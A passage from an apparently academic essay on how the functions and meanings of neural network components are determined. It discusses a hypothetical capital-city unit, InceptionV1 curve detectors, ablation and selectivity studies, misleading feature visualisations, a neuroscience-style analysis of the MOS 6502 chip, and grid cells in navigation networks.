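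K clearly carries information about capitals. Its training history is less helpful, because next-word predictions are judged against a text, regardless of the facts about Australia. Coelho Mollo and Millière call next-word prediction the model's proximate function. They think a model can also acquire ultimate functions, which it performs by predicting words, and that fine-tuning with human feedback is the best source of them. People rank several answers to the same prompt by criteria such as truthfulness. Engineers train a second model to predict those rankings, then adjust the language model to score well with it. If this process keeps K because K helps to produce true answers, then K's success depends on the facts, and "Sydney" is a misrepresentation. K need not be very accurate for this to hold. Prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm harms them much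 less than a missed predator.

But fine-tuning rewards the answers that raters rank highly. If the raters also think Sydney is the capital, they will reward K for saying so. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe the process more bluntly, as training a model to predict text and then to tell people what they want to hear. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the engineers asked for truthful answers, so a rater who rewards "Sydney" has made a mistake. That is fair, but it takes the standard from what the engineers intended rather than from what training rewarded, which is already close to the deployment account.

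Goldstein and Levinstein also think that prediction alone may favour components that track the world, since some grasp of physics would help a model predict the words of a physics textbook. Their best example is a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. Probes could read the state of each of the 64 squares from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7 per cent, and changing those activations changed the moves that the model predicted. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar argument, more tentatively, about models trained on game moves. The argument is strongest for games because knowing the board helps to predict the next legal move. Web text is less reliable, so learning to predict it favoured a K that tracks capitals only as far as writers do.

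The 2026 conference paper *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* opposes this historical approach, which it also attributes to Butlin's *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2023). An etiological function is one that a part has because of its causal history, and metasemantics is the study of what gives a state its meaning. The paper offers an alternative, discussed below after an objection to the historical view that concerns gradient descent itself.

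### Whether gradient descent is a kind of selection

Goldstein and Levinstein compare training to evolution. Weights that reduce the error tend to stay, much as traits that help an organism reproduce do. They don't think it matters that mutations are random while gradient descent changes weights in the direction that lowers the error, since evolution and training both produce a standard of normal functioning.

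They are probably right about randomness, but natural selection also differs from gradient descent because it selects among existing variants. Some frogs had better eyes than others and left more offspring. Gradient descent usually adjusts a single network, so there were no competing versions of K.

Suppose K affects the Australian sentence through a single weight, *w*, and the model considers only the two cities. The probability it gives to Sydney is 1/(1 + e^(−*w*)), which is 0.5 when *w* is 0. With natural logarithms, the average slope of the error is the model's probability minus the actual frequency, or 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. The slope is negative, so raising *w* lowers the error. With a step size of 1, gradient descent raises *w* to 0.1 and the probability to about 0.525. Further steps bring *w* to about 0.405, where the probability is 0.6 and the slope is zero. If something then pushed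 *w* up to 0.8, the probability would be 0.69, the slope would be +0.09, and the next step would bring *w* back down.

*w* has its value because of how that value affects the error, even though nothing here competed with anything. On broader accounts of function, this is enough to give *w* a function. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, Justin Garson and Nicholas Shea allow a part to get its function from natural selection or from another historical process that stabilises it, such as learning from feedback. Coelho Mollo and Millière also cite Shea for the view that learning may be enough without selection.

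Training stabilises a weight because of the weight's effect on the model's predictions. On the selected-effect account, a part has a function when its effect explains why it is there. A boulder at the bottom of a valley also returns to its place after a push, but nobody thinks it has a function there, because it doesn't stay there by doing anything useful. Stabilisation can therefore give a weight a function, except on versions of the account that require competing variants.

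Even on those versions, some parts of a single network may count as competing, as synapses in a brain do on accounts that treat pruning as competition. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a model learning modular addition, in which sums wrap round as hours do on a clock. The model first memorised its training examples, then developed a general method, and finally lost the components that did the memorising. That looks like one part displacing another, though many components will have had no such competitor.

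Engineers also choose among whole models, and Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that AI systems undergo this kind of selection at least as much as other artefacts do. But a company that trains ten models and keeps the best one also keeps any parts of it that do nothing. In Sober's terms, there is selection *of* every part of the chosen model, but selection *for* a part only if it helped the model get chosen.

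### Parts that nobody intended

People usually give a machine's parts their functions by intending each part to do something. A watchmaker, for example, fits a spring to drive the hands. In *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024), Hurshman argues that components of opaque neural networks can't get functions this way. Training produces a component, and because the engineers don't know how it works, they lack the beliefs about it that such an intention would require.

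*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* replies with the example of Roman concrete, which survives unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have known this. The paper holds that forming those structures was still the minerals' function, because that was how they contributed to what the Romans wanted from the concrete.

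The paper applies the same reasoning to neural networks. The company only has to intend its chatbot to answer questions correctly. K gets its function from helping the chatbot do this, whatever the engineers know about K and however K arose.

This is a good answer to Hurshman, because it shows how intentions about a whole could set a standard for parts that nobody knows about. It is less effective against the historical view. If Roman builders kept using the recipe because their harbours held together, then the minerals' effect helps explain why later concrete contained them, and a selected-effect theorist can also say that the minerals were there to form plates. The two accounts disagree only about something like the first batch. On the deployment account, its minerals had a function as soon as they helped the concrete do what its makers wanted, whereas on the selected-effect account they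 had none until the recipe's success led somebody to repeat it.

The deployment account also leaves some doubt about what K does to help. K contributes to correct answers by supplying the city that writers name, which is usually the capital. If that is its function, K performs it for Australia too, and the chatbot answers wrongly although no component has failed. The company's purpose favours describing the function as supplying the capital, because only that would help with all 100 countries. But Neander described the frog's signal by what the frog's eye can respond to, and her reason applies here, since K has access to capitals only through what people write.

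Permanent failure is harder for the deployment account to accommodate. Suppose a disk error corrupts K after the chatbot's release, and K never raises the probability of any city again. K no longer contributes to correct answers, so on a literal reading of the account it has no function and can't be malfunctioning. The paper says that a malfunctioning component fails to make its "characteristic contribution". For the corrupted K, that presumably means what it did before the error or what it still does in undamaged copies of the model. The first is a fact about K's history, though its history of use rather than training.

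The paper favours deployment functions mainly because they suit the aims of interpretability. Researchers want to predict failures, correct bad behaviour and build models that serve people better, so they need to explain how components contribute to the tasks people now use a model for, even if training stabilised those components for something else.

K supports only part of this argument. The company's purpose explains why "Sydney" is a failure. But a researcher who relied on purpose alone and labelled K "supplies the capital" would wrongly expect the chatbot to answer "Canberra". The label that comes from training, "supplies the city that writers name", predicts the mistake and suggests where to look for the other four. The researcher could also have found that label without knowing anything about K's training, by testing K on all 100 countries.

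The views also differ on real systems. In a project called SayCan, a language model turned instructions such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot, such as "find an apple" and "pick up the apple". Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that the robot's actions gave the language model any new connection to the world, because nobody trained the model on whether those actions succeeded. On the deployment account, people's use of the whole system to fetch things is enough to give a function to any component that helped. The disagreement is smaller for newer robots. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which are trained on images, bodily states and sequences of actions, so training itself favours some internal states because they help the robot act successfully.

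Coelho Mollo and Millière do allow that a function can arise in one way without further training of the weights. A prompt that contains examples can set a new task with its own standard of success, and they count the model's response to those examples as learning because researchers have compared its effect to gradient descent. If the company put five correct answers before every customer's question, K might have the function of supplying true capitals until the conversation ended. But training has not kept K for that purpose. The standard comes from whoever wrote the prompt, so this looks much more like use than history.

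### Two networks with the same weights

Suppose two networks have identical weights by coincidence. Engineers trained the first only to predict web text, and the second by rewarding true answers to questions that never mentioned Australia. In both, K pushes the output towards "Sydney".

On the selected-effect account, K performed its function in the first network but produced an error in the second, where training had kept it because it supplied true answers. On the deployment account, K produces the same error in both networks if a company uses both to answer questions. On the causal-role account, K contributes the same thing to both networks' capacities.

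Only one of the two identical components is wrong, odd as that may seem, just as a perfect forgery of a banknote differs from a real one only in where it came from. The more serious problem for interpretability is that a researcher who has only the weights could carry out every possible ablation and interchange intervention and get the same results from both networks. The researcher would need the training records to find K's selected-effect function, and would need to know who is using the network, and for what, to find its deployment function. Experiments on the network can establish what K responds to and what it affects. On both accounts, that evidence is necessary but not sufficient to determine K's function.

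A third network might get the same weights from a random number generator. It would answer 95 of the 100 questions correctly, yet on the selected-effect account none of its components would have a function, just as the useful trait of Dong and Piccinini's mutant bacterium has none. On the deployment account, its components would have functions once somebody used it. Such a network will never occur in practice, but engineers can edit weights by hand. If an engineer changes K to supply "Canberra", no training has favoured the change. Someone who counts technological design as a form of selection can say that K now has the function of supplying "Canberra" because the engineer chose that effect, but this again relies on somebody's purpose.

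### Users who want different things

A school uses the chatbot to answer pupils' questions. A polling firm uses the same model, perhaps on the same server, to find out which mistakes people commonly make. The answer "Sydney" is a failure for the school and a success for the firm.

The definition of deployment functions covers what people design, deploy or use a system to do, so the model has both functions. These don't contradict each other as long as one says whose purpose is meant, but the statement "K represents capitals" is then incomplete. This is close to Cummins's view that functions are relative to an interest, except that analysts can't choose any capacity they like, because somebody must actually have the purpose. The definition also doesn't rank designers, deployers and users. If a developer designs the model to tell the truth and a user wants plausible wrong answers for a quiz,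 the definition gives no reason to prefer either standard.

On the selected-effect account, neither the school nor the polling firm affects K's function. But a training history can contain conflicts too. Predicting web text favoured "Sydney", and later fine-tuning might reward "Canberra". Researchers have also observed attention heads changing roles during training, so what first favoured a component may not be what kept it. A selected-effect theorist has to decide which period of training determines a component's function.

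Engineers can at least investigate these conflicts in a way that biologists can't. They can go back to the weights saved before fine-tuning and repeat the fine-tuning without the reward for truthfulness. If K turns out the same, that reward probably wasn't why K persisted.

### A part that training never favoured

Suppose that another unit, J, arose as a by-product of other weights and did not affect the error on any training text. The company's chat window puts the word "Question:" above whatever the customer types. That layout never occurred in training, but J happens to respond to it by suppressing the model's tendency to follow one question with another. This improves the answers, though nobody at the company knows why they improved.

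On the selected-effect account, J has no function. It is a spandrel that turned out to be useful, and Gould and Vrba would call its usefulness an effect. On the deployment account, J has a function immediately, like the minerals in the first batch of concrete. If the company redesigns the window next month and J stops responding, J loses that function even though it hasn't changed or broken. Parts therefore gain and lose functions rather easily on this account. But an engineer who asked what J did for the product would learn very little from being told that it had no function.

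The company might later test a version of the model without J, find that customers get worse answers, and keep J for that reason. From then on, J would have a function on both accounts, much like the coin tester that the owner in Panama decided to keep.

Training can also favour a part that is useless in deployment. Many web pages end with "Share this article", so a component that predicts those words would lower the training error. It would have a selected-effect function but contribute nothing to answering questions. If the chatbot ends an answer about Australia with "Share this article", engineers can tell that something went wrong just from the company's purpose for the chatbot. To prevent similar mistakes, they would also want to know that the component is left over from predicting web pages, so that they can look for others like it.

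## Curve detectors in an image classifier

Component K was hypothetical, but researchers have investigated a few real units in similar detail. The best documented are the curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier from the mid-2010s. Its designers trained it to label the contents of photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and did not train it specifically to find curves.

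Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used curve detectors in *Zoom In* to introduce research on circuits, a new approach to interpretability. They claimed that neural networks consist of understandable features, that weights connect these features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Most researchers accept that early layers contain edge detectors, but many doubt that later units detect ears or faces. Curve detectors were a modest starting point between these two cases.

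InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, in which each unit applies the same weights at every position in the image. Its curve detectors are ten units in an early layer called 3b. Each responds best to curves that face a particular way and have a radius of about 60 pixels. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) spent months studying these units for *Curve Detectors*, though they had expected to spend a week.

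### What makes the units active

The researchers first produced optimised images by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise a unit's activation. For the curve detectors, this always produced curves, even when the procedure also rewarded variety.

Optimised images help to rule out things that merely accompany curves. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate unit 379 of layer 3b show clocks, so someone who looked only at photographs might call it a clock detector. Everything in an optimised image is there because it raised the unit's activation, and the image optimised for unit 379 shows a curve.

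An optimised image shows only what activates a unit most, and the unit might also respond weakly to something different. Cammarata and colleagues therefore sampled patches of photographs from across unit 379's range of activations. Without seeing the activations, Cammarata sorted more than 800 patches by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and images with no curve. When the unit was strongly active, the image nearly always contained a curve of the right kind.

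But the unit is active in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. To estimate how much the weak activations matter, the researchers weighted each activation by its size. For example, 90 activations of 10 contribute 900 to the total, while two activations of 500 contribute 1,000. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's total activation.

The remaining 45% is a lot for a unit that supposedly has no meaningful second function. Cammarata and colleagues attributed it to labelling errors and noisy images. They worked out which units in the previous layer had contributed to each activation, made pictures of what those units respond to, and found subtle curves that Cammarata had missed. They suggested that the unit was a "superhuman curve detector" in these cases.

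This may be right, but the earlier units respond largely to lines and smaller curves, so a picture assembled from them could easily look like a curve. The explanation also resembles those Gould and Lewontin criticized, because a response to a photograph without a visible curve becomes evidence that the photograph contains one. A better test would be to ask people who didn't know the hypothesis to look for curves in those photographs and in others that left the unit inactive.

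The drawn curves are stronger evidence. Cammarata and colleagues generated simple images of curves with different orientations and curvatures, and some raised a unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. Changes in colour and brightness made little difference. Straight edges also activated the units somewhat, so the units might have been responding to any shape with the right orientation. The researchers tested this with angles made of two straight lines. Activation was highest when an angle most resembled the unit's preferred curve, and it rose further as the researchers rounded the corner into an arc.

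These drawings are stronger evidence than the optimised images that curves *cause* the activation, because the experimenters chose exactly what to change. They also showed that the units are fragile, since barely perceptible changes in a curve could alter the activation by several standard deviations.

Finally, the researchers rotated photographs that strongly activated one of the units. As that unit's activation fell, the activation of the unit for the next orientation rose. This would not have happened if the ten units had responded to ten different kinds of object that tended to have curved edges. There were gaps at some orientations, which Cammarata and colleagues attributed partly to other units that respond to curves in two directions.

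### How the network builds and uses curve detectors

The remaining evidence comes from the weights. The layer before 3b contains simpler curve detectors, and a five-by-five grid of weights connects each of them to each curve detector in 3b. When two connected detectors prefer similar orientations, the large positive weights in their grid form a curve. The earlier detector therefore contributes most when it responds to a short piece of curve at a position along that curve. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights, so they reduce the 3b detector's activation.

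A hidden second cause of activation would need weights of its own. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of one when they read the weights, which makes it less likely, though they admit that they can't explain many of the smaller weights.

They also looked at which later units receive the curve detectors' output. These include units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, all of which could use information about curves. It would have been much more surprising if the main recipients had been units for fur or sky.

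Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, built a replacement for the natural curve detectors by setting the weights of a small network by hand, following their account of how the detectors work. On drawn curves, the artificial units responded approximately as the natural ones did across a range of radii and orientations. An account that merely sounded plausible would probably not have produced working units. However, the artificial units tolerate changes of colour and texture less well than the natural ones, so the account explains how the natural units respond to shape better than it explains how they ignore colour and texture. The replacement also doesn't rule out that the natural units have a second function besides responding to curves in the way described.

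The photographs and drawings show that these units carry information about curves, which meets Harding's first condition for representation. The second condition is that the network uses this information. The connections to circle and spiral units are good evidence that later layers receive it, but to show that the classifier relies on it, researchers would still need a test like Harding's, which removes the information and measures performance.

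None of the evidence shows that the unit can misrepresent, which is the third condition. Cammarata and colleagues say that noisy images may cause the unit to "misfire", but calling this a misfire assumes that the unit is for detecting curves.

### Whether "curve" is the right word

In photographs, many curves are the edges of rounded objects. The units also respond more strongly when the colour changes across the curve, as it often does at the edge of an object. The description "boundary of a rounded object" would therefore fit the photographs and the optimised images about as well as "curve" does.

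The drawn curves activated the units strongly without depicting any object, which seems to favour "curve" over "object boundary" as what the units represent. "Curve" is clearly the better description of what they respond to. But a frog also snaps at lead pellets, and Millikan still says that the signal from its eye means food. By the same reasoning, the units could represent object boundaries and misrepresent drawn curves as boundaries.

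Circuits researchers have labeled units in both ways. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes units that respond when one side of a patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth. This often happens where a sharp object stands against a blurred background, and Olah and colleagues think the units are useful because they detect such boundaries. But the units also respond to changes of detail where there is no boundary, so the article concludes that they are not boundary detectors. It names them after the pattern they respond to, as Neander does with the frog's signal.

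In tests with drawn curves, unit 406 of layer 4a, the layer after 3b, looked like a detector for upward-facing curves, but confusingly it also responded to curves at two other angles. The photographs that activated it showed the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so Cammarata and colleagues decided it was better to call it a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions. They give this as an example of how interpretability can be subjective, and say that researchers have to make a "judgement call" in this layer.

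More evidence could reduce the need for judgement. Researchers could collect photographs of curves that are not the edges of rounded objects, such as arcs painted on flat walls. They could then set the curve detectors' activations at those curves to the values they have for a plain wall. If the classifier then named the photographs more accurately, the original activations would be errors by Harding's standard, which would favour "boundary of a rounded object". If accuracy fell, the detectors' responses to curves that were not boundaries had been helping the classifier.

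The result might also differ between later units. The detector's response to a painted arc could cause an error in a unit for three-dimensional shape but be necessary for a spiral unit. In that case, "curve" would be the better label for the detector, because it describes information that both units can use. It is also the label with the most evidence for now.

The label "curve" doesn't fully describe what these units detect, because they respond more strongly when short lines cross the edge of the curve at right angles. Cammarata and colleagues call this effect combing. They suggest that it might help the network detect fur, or objects such as wheels with spokes and clocks with marks around the rim. It might also be a side effect of a convenient way to build curve detectors, which would make it a spandrel in Gould and Lewontin's sense. They don't think any of these explanations is clearly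 better than the others.

Comparing networks is not enough to identify spandrels, because accidental features may recur as well as useful ones. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully, including several with different designs, though they call their evidence for the wider claim of universality anecdotal. Combing also recurs across models. This recurrence suggests that curve detectors and combing each have a cause common to the models, but it doesn't show whether training favoured either one for its own effect.

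### Units that respond to unrelated things

Many units in InceptionV1 are hard to describe with a single label. Unit 55 of layer 4e, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether these shared some subtle feature, but images optimised to activate the unit showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. In most philosophical examples, a theory of meaning has to exclude descriptions such as "a quarter or a slug", but here "a cat face, a car front or a cat leg" seems to be correct.

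Polysemantic units make circuits much harder to read. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them represents 25 possible relationships.

A network can mix unrelated things in one unit even after it has separated them. Layer 4c contains a unit that responds to cars, with wheels at the bottom of the patch and windows at the top. The next layer spreads the information about cars over several units that respond mainly to dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and suggest that it allows a network to carry more features than it has units. A layer with *n* units has only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still tell which one is present.

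*Zoom In* defines features as directions, so a feature need not be a single unit. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied a sparse autoencoder, a method that learns a dictionary of directions from a network's activations, to the early layers. It found additional curve detectors that filled gaps between the known ones, and it separated some polysemantic units into simpler features. These results support the claim that InceptionV1 detects curves, but count against treating the original ten units as the complete set of curve detectors.

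### Whether selective units matter more

A unit can respond to something recognisable without mattering much to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether units that respond mainly to one category of image matter more than others. They calculated each unit's class selectivity as:

selectivity = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*)

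Here *a* is the unit's average activation for the category that activates it most, and *b* is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 9 for dogs and 1 for every other category scores 0.8, while one that averages 5 for every category scores 0.

They then removed units and measured how much worse the network performed. In a network that recognised handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of that effect came from the early layers. In a larger ImageNet network, removing selective units was no more damaging than removing unselective ones.

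Overall accuracy can hide some of the damage from removing a unit, though. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing a single unit could substantially reduce accuracy on particular categories while having little effect on overall accuracy. It also found that units were more specialised than randomly chosen directions. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, note that removing a unit can also improve accuracy on some categories, which offsets losses on others.

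Redundancy can also hide a unit's function when units are removed one at a time. Suppose the toy fire alarm's output added unit C's activation as well as A's and B's. With smoke and heat present, the alarm would still sound if either A or C were removed alone, so each would seem useless, but removing both would silence it. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an experiment in which removing several units together suggested that selectivity was mildly beneficial, although removing them one at a time had suggested otherwise.

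Leavitt and Morcos avoided ablation by adding a term to the measure of error used in training, which penalised or rewarded class selectivity. They trained 20 networks for each setting. Discouraging selectivity raised one network's accuracy by more than 2%. In another, they reduced average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of only about 2%. Encouraging selectivity made every network worse. The penalty also reduced selectivity in combinations of units, so the selectivity had not simply moved there from single units.

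These results are a good reason to doubt that an image classifier relies on a cat unit to recognise cats, but they are much less of a problem for curve detectors. Clocks, cups and wheels all have curves, so even a perfect curve detector could have low class selectivity and be classed as unselective in these experiments. Morcos and colleagues say that they did not test selectivity for features. The closest evidence is a 2018 experiment by Ukita, which Leavitt and Morcos describe, on selectivity for edge orientation, which is much more like curvature than a category such as "cat" is. Removing units that were highly selective for orientation reduced accuracy more than removing units that were not.

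### Optimised images that mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) challenged a different part of the evidence in *Don't trust your eyes*. They built networks in which a unit's optimised image was unrelated to how the unit responded to photographs.

In their main example, they started with two units in InceptionV1, one for feathers and one for doughnuts. They added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from the artificial images that appear during optimisation, and connected all three to a new unit. The classifier suppresses the doughnut signal when the input is a photograph, so that the new unit behaves like the feather unit, and suppresses the feather signal when the input is artificial. Someone who optimised an image for the new unit would see a doughnut and conclude that the unit detects doughnuts, although in photographs it responds only to feathers.

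Geirhos and colleagues used the same method to make units' optimised images show an arbitrary picture, such as the Mona Lisa. They altered the optimised images for every unit in the last layer, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a different network, they gave all 512 units in one layer nearly identical optimised images without changing its accuracy.

An ordinary network is unlikely to contain a circuit like this, because someone would have to add it. But Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified InceptionV1. In each layer, they compared the activations produced by a category's optimised image with those produced by photographs of the same category. In about the first two-thirds of the layers, the optimised image's activations were no more similar to those of the photographs than activations from photographs of unrelated categories were. The similarity increased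 only in the last third.

They also proved that the problem doesn't depend on how the images are made. Two units could both be most active for the same image of a curve and least active for the same blank image. For every other image, the first might be almost as active as it is for the curve, and the second almost inactive. Their optimised images would be identical, but the first unit would respond to nearly everything and the second would be a curve detector. Without strong assumptions about a unit, its most and least activating images are not even enough to tell whether its response to a third image is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

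Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images to explore hypotheses, not to confirm them. The hypothesis about curves is also supported by tests with drawn curves and angles, which measured the units' responses between the extremes. Optimised images don't provide this information. The test on the unmodified network used optimised images for units in the last layer, so it doesn't show that the ones for the curve detectors are misleading.

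Researchers don't spend months studying most units. Cammarata and colleagues say that people can usually understand the main function of a family of units at a glance, from optimised images and the photographs that activate it. Geirhos and colleagues' results cast much more doubt on that claim than on the claim about curves. They warn that even using optimised images and photographs together may not be reliable, because other researchers have manipulated the photographs that appear as a unit's top examples.

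## Neuroscience methods tested on a microprocessor and on simulated navigators

Nobody designed InceptionV1's curve detectors, so Cammarata and colleagues had no specification to check their account against. Researchers can test a method more directly by using it on a system whose parts have known functions, to see whether they can identify those functions. They can also use it on a system that lacks some function, to see whether they appear to find it anyway. Neuroscientists have done both, with methods much like those used in interpretability, such as disabling parts one at a time and recording what makes each part active.

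### A chip with a known design

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer and, in an almost identical version, in an early Atari games console. Engineers understand this chip completely. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then either changes the numbers in its registers (small internal stores) or exchanges data with the rest of the machine. To add two numbers, it uses its arithmetic logic unit, which contains adders made of logic gates, which are in turn made of transistors, or electrical switches. Jonas and Kording judged each neuroscience method by whether it led towards this description.

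An earlier team had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope and mapped 3,510 transistors and their connections. The map was accurate enough for a simulated chip to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds of each game. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play, so the chip's "behaviour" was only starting a game and drawing its opening frames.

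They then disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game reached its first frame.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 45% |
| One | 186 | 5% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors on the map, but this doesn't affect the argument.)

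The transistors help to perform simple operations such as addition, which any program might use, so Jonas and Kording reject the idea of a "Donkey Kong transistor". But someone who found 186 brain cells like these transistors might announce that each was specialised for one behaviour.

For example, suppose that disabling a certain transistor stops an adder from carrying. The adder can still compute 5 + 2, because in binary 101 + 010 makes 111, or 7, without carrying. But for 5 + 3, which is 101 + 011, it gives 110, or 6, instead of 8. If Donkey Kong is the only game that has to carry before its first frame, it will be the only one that fails to start.

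On Cummins's account, this transistor does have a function relative to the chip's capacity to start Donkey Kong. But that function is to help with carrying, which the label "Donkey Kong transistor" leaves out. Someone relying on the label might also wrongly predict that a spreadsheet program could run without the transistor. The mistake is to assume that the chip's parts divide up in the same way as the games the experimenters chose. The chip's designers were building a general-purpose processor, so they had no reason to divide it that way. Running more programs would quickly expose the mistake, and Jonas and Kording expect that their results would not generalise to other games.

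The test is also rather coarse. A transistor in the "none" row might be essential a second after the first frame. Forcing a transistor to stay on may also put the circuit into an abnormal state, just as holding a unit at zero can in a neural network, and some of the 1,560 transistors may have stopped every game for that reason.

### Tuning curves and other analyses

Neuroscientists often plot how a cell's firing rate depends on some property of a stimulus, and call the result a tuning curve. Jonas and Kording treated each transistor's switch from off to on as a nerve impulse, and plotted the rate of these switches against the brightness of the pixel most recently displayed. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but they knew from the chip's design that none of the five they present is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. They think the tuning probably comes from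 differences between stages of the game. If the screen is bright while the chip is doing a lot of addition, a transistor in an adder will switch on more often when pixels are bright. A probe for brightness would do well on such a transistor for much the same reason that a probe for fire does well on the idle unit C in the toy alarm.

Other methods were partly successful. Granger causality, for example, tests whether the past activity of one region helps predict the future activity of another. It correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, a store for results, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. In Donkey Kong, it wrongly indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

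Jonas and Kording also used a method that summarises the activity of all the transistors as a few underlying signals. They chose to extract six because that number gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 signals that they knew the chip used. Some of the six closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed its switching between reading from memory and writing to it. The method therefore recovered real parts of the design, but knowing that a chip has a clock explains little about how it computes. Researchers who study brains also have no such list of known signals to check their results against.

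### Better experiments on the same chip

An obvious objection is that Jonas and Kording used the wrong behaviours and the wrong methods. Starting a video game involves many operations at once, so it is a poor test of what any one part does. Jonas and Kording largely accept this. They say that disabling transistors would have been more informative if they had also controlled exactly which code was running, for instance by making the chip repeat a single calculation. They didn't do so because biologists can't usually get an animal to use only one kind of computation. They also think it would help to compare several processors and to use methods designed to find parts within parts. They criticise neuroscientists' current approaches, but don't claim that the chip is beyond understanding.

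Interpretability researchers have an advantage over biologists here because they can give a network any input they like, including inputs that isolate one property, such as the drawn curves and angles in the InceptionV1 research. But someone has to suspect that addition is a separate operation on the chip before writing a program that only adds. Jonas and Kording noted that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip had them. Electrical engineers can supply this idea for a chip, but researchers studying a trained network have to guess, and they usually assume that its parts divide up the work as a sensible engineer might have designed them to.

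An experiment can test a guess about what part of a chip does. Suppose a researcher thinks a certain wire holds the first carry in binary addition. The researcher could record the wire's value during 5 + 3, when there is a carry, and insert that value during 5 + 2, when there isn't. An extra carry into the second column is worth 2, so the answer should rise from 7 to 9. A wire that merely tended to be active during additions would be very unlikely to pass this test, which is called an interchange intervention. The test relies only on a prediction derived from the proposed mechanism, so the researcher doesn't have to assume that the chip is well designed.

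These failures may not carry over to brains or neural networks, which differ from a chip in important ways. A small team designed the chip, it has little redundancy, and losing any one of nearly half its transistors stops every game from starting. Removing one unit from an image classifier rarely does so much damage. Still, Jonas and Kording's simulated chip was fully accessible and perfectly predictable, which should have made it easier to understand than a brain. Their results are therefore a good reason to distrust labels for single parts that rest only on lesions and tuning curves.

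### Networks that learn to track their position

The brains of rats and other mammals contain place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in one or several spots. They also contain grid cells, each of which fires at many spots that form a triangular lattice across the floor. One influential hypothesis is that this lattice helps the animal with path integration, which means tracking its position by adding up its own movements.

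Some researchers tried to test this answer by training artificial networks to path-integrate and examining their hidden units. Banino and colleagues (2018) and Cueva and Wei (2018) reported units with grid-like activity. *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2019) offers a mathematical explanation of why such patterns emerge when networks learn to navigate. A later paper, *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, reports that networks trained to path-integrate develop hexagonal grid cells if their activations can't be negative.

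Dennett defended this kind of inference from good design to function. Training seems to make it safer, because gradient descent finds the solution without using the fact that brains contain lattices. But programmers also choose how the network's output represents its position, and that choice turned out to matter a great deal.

### What produced the lattices

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square. Each network received a starting position and then a stream of velocities, and had to output its current position. The researchers varied the architecture, activation function, training procedure and form of the output, concentrating on settings that had produced grids before.

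Some networks gave position as output in the form of two coordinates. Others had many output units and learned to make each one active near its own preferred spot. Researchers often call these units place cells. In the simplest version, each unit's target activity was highest at its preferred spot and faded in every direction. In another version, a ring of negative target values surrounded this peak.

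Schaeffer and colleagues counted a network as successful at path integration if its error was below 10 centimetres, and as possibly having grid cells if at least one hidden unit scored above a threshold for triangular-lattice symmetry. Most networks succeeded at path integration, but few had such a unit. Networks trained with coordinates or simple bumps as targets developed no lattices. Lattices appeared only when the targets had a negative surround, and then only for a narrow range of shapes.

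The theory behind Sorscher and colleagues' explanation helps to show why. Any pattern of activity across an arena is a sum of a uniform level and ripples of different spacings. According to the theory, training strengthens some of these components more than others, depending on the targets, and the strongest component dominates. Suppose each target is a bump with a width and height of 1, minus another bump that is twice as wide and has height *b*. In a simplified calculation, and leaving out a constant factor, the strength of each component is:

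strength(*k*) = (e^(−*k*²/2) − 4*b* e^(−2*k*²))²

A larger *k* means more closely spaced ripples, and *k* = 0 means uniform activity.

| Target for each output unit | Strength of uniform activity | Strongest ripple | Lattice expected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple bump (*b* = 0) | 1 | Always below 1 | No |
| Surround from an equally high bump (*b* = 1) | 9 | Always below 9 | No |
| Surround from a bump a quarter as high (*b* = ¼) | 0 | 0.22 | Yes |

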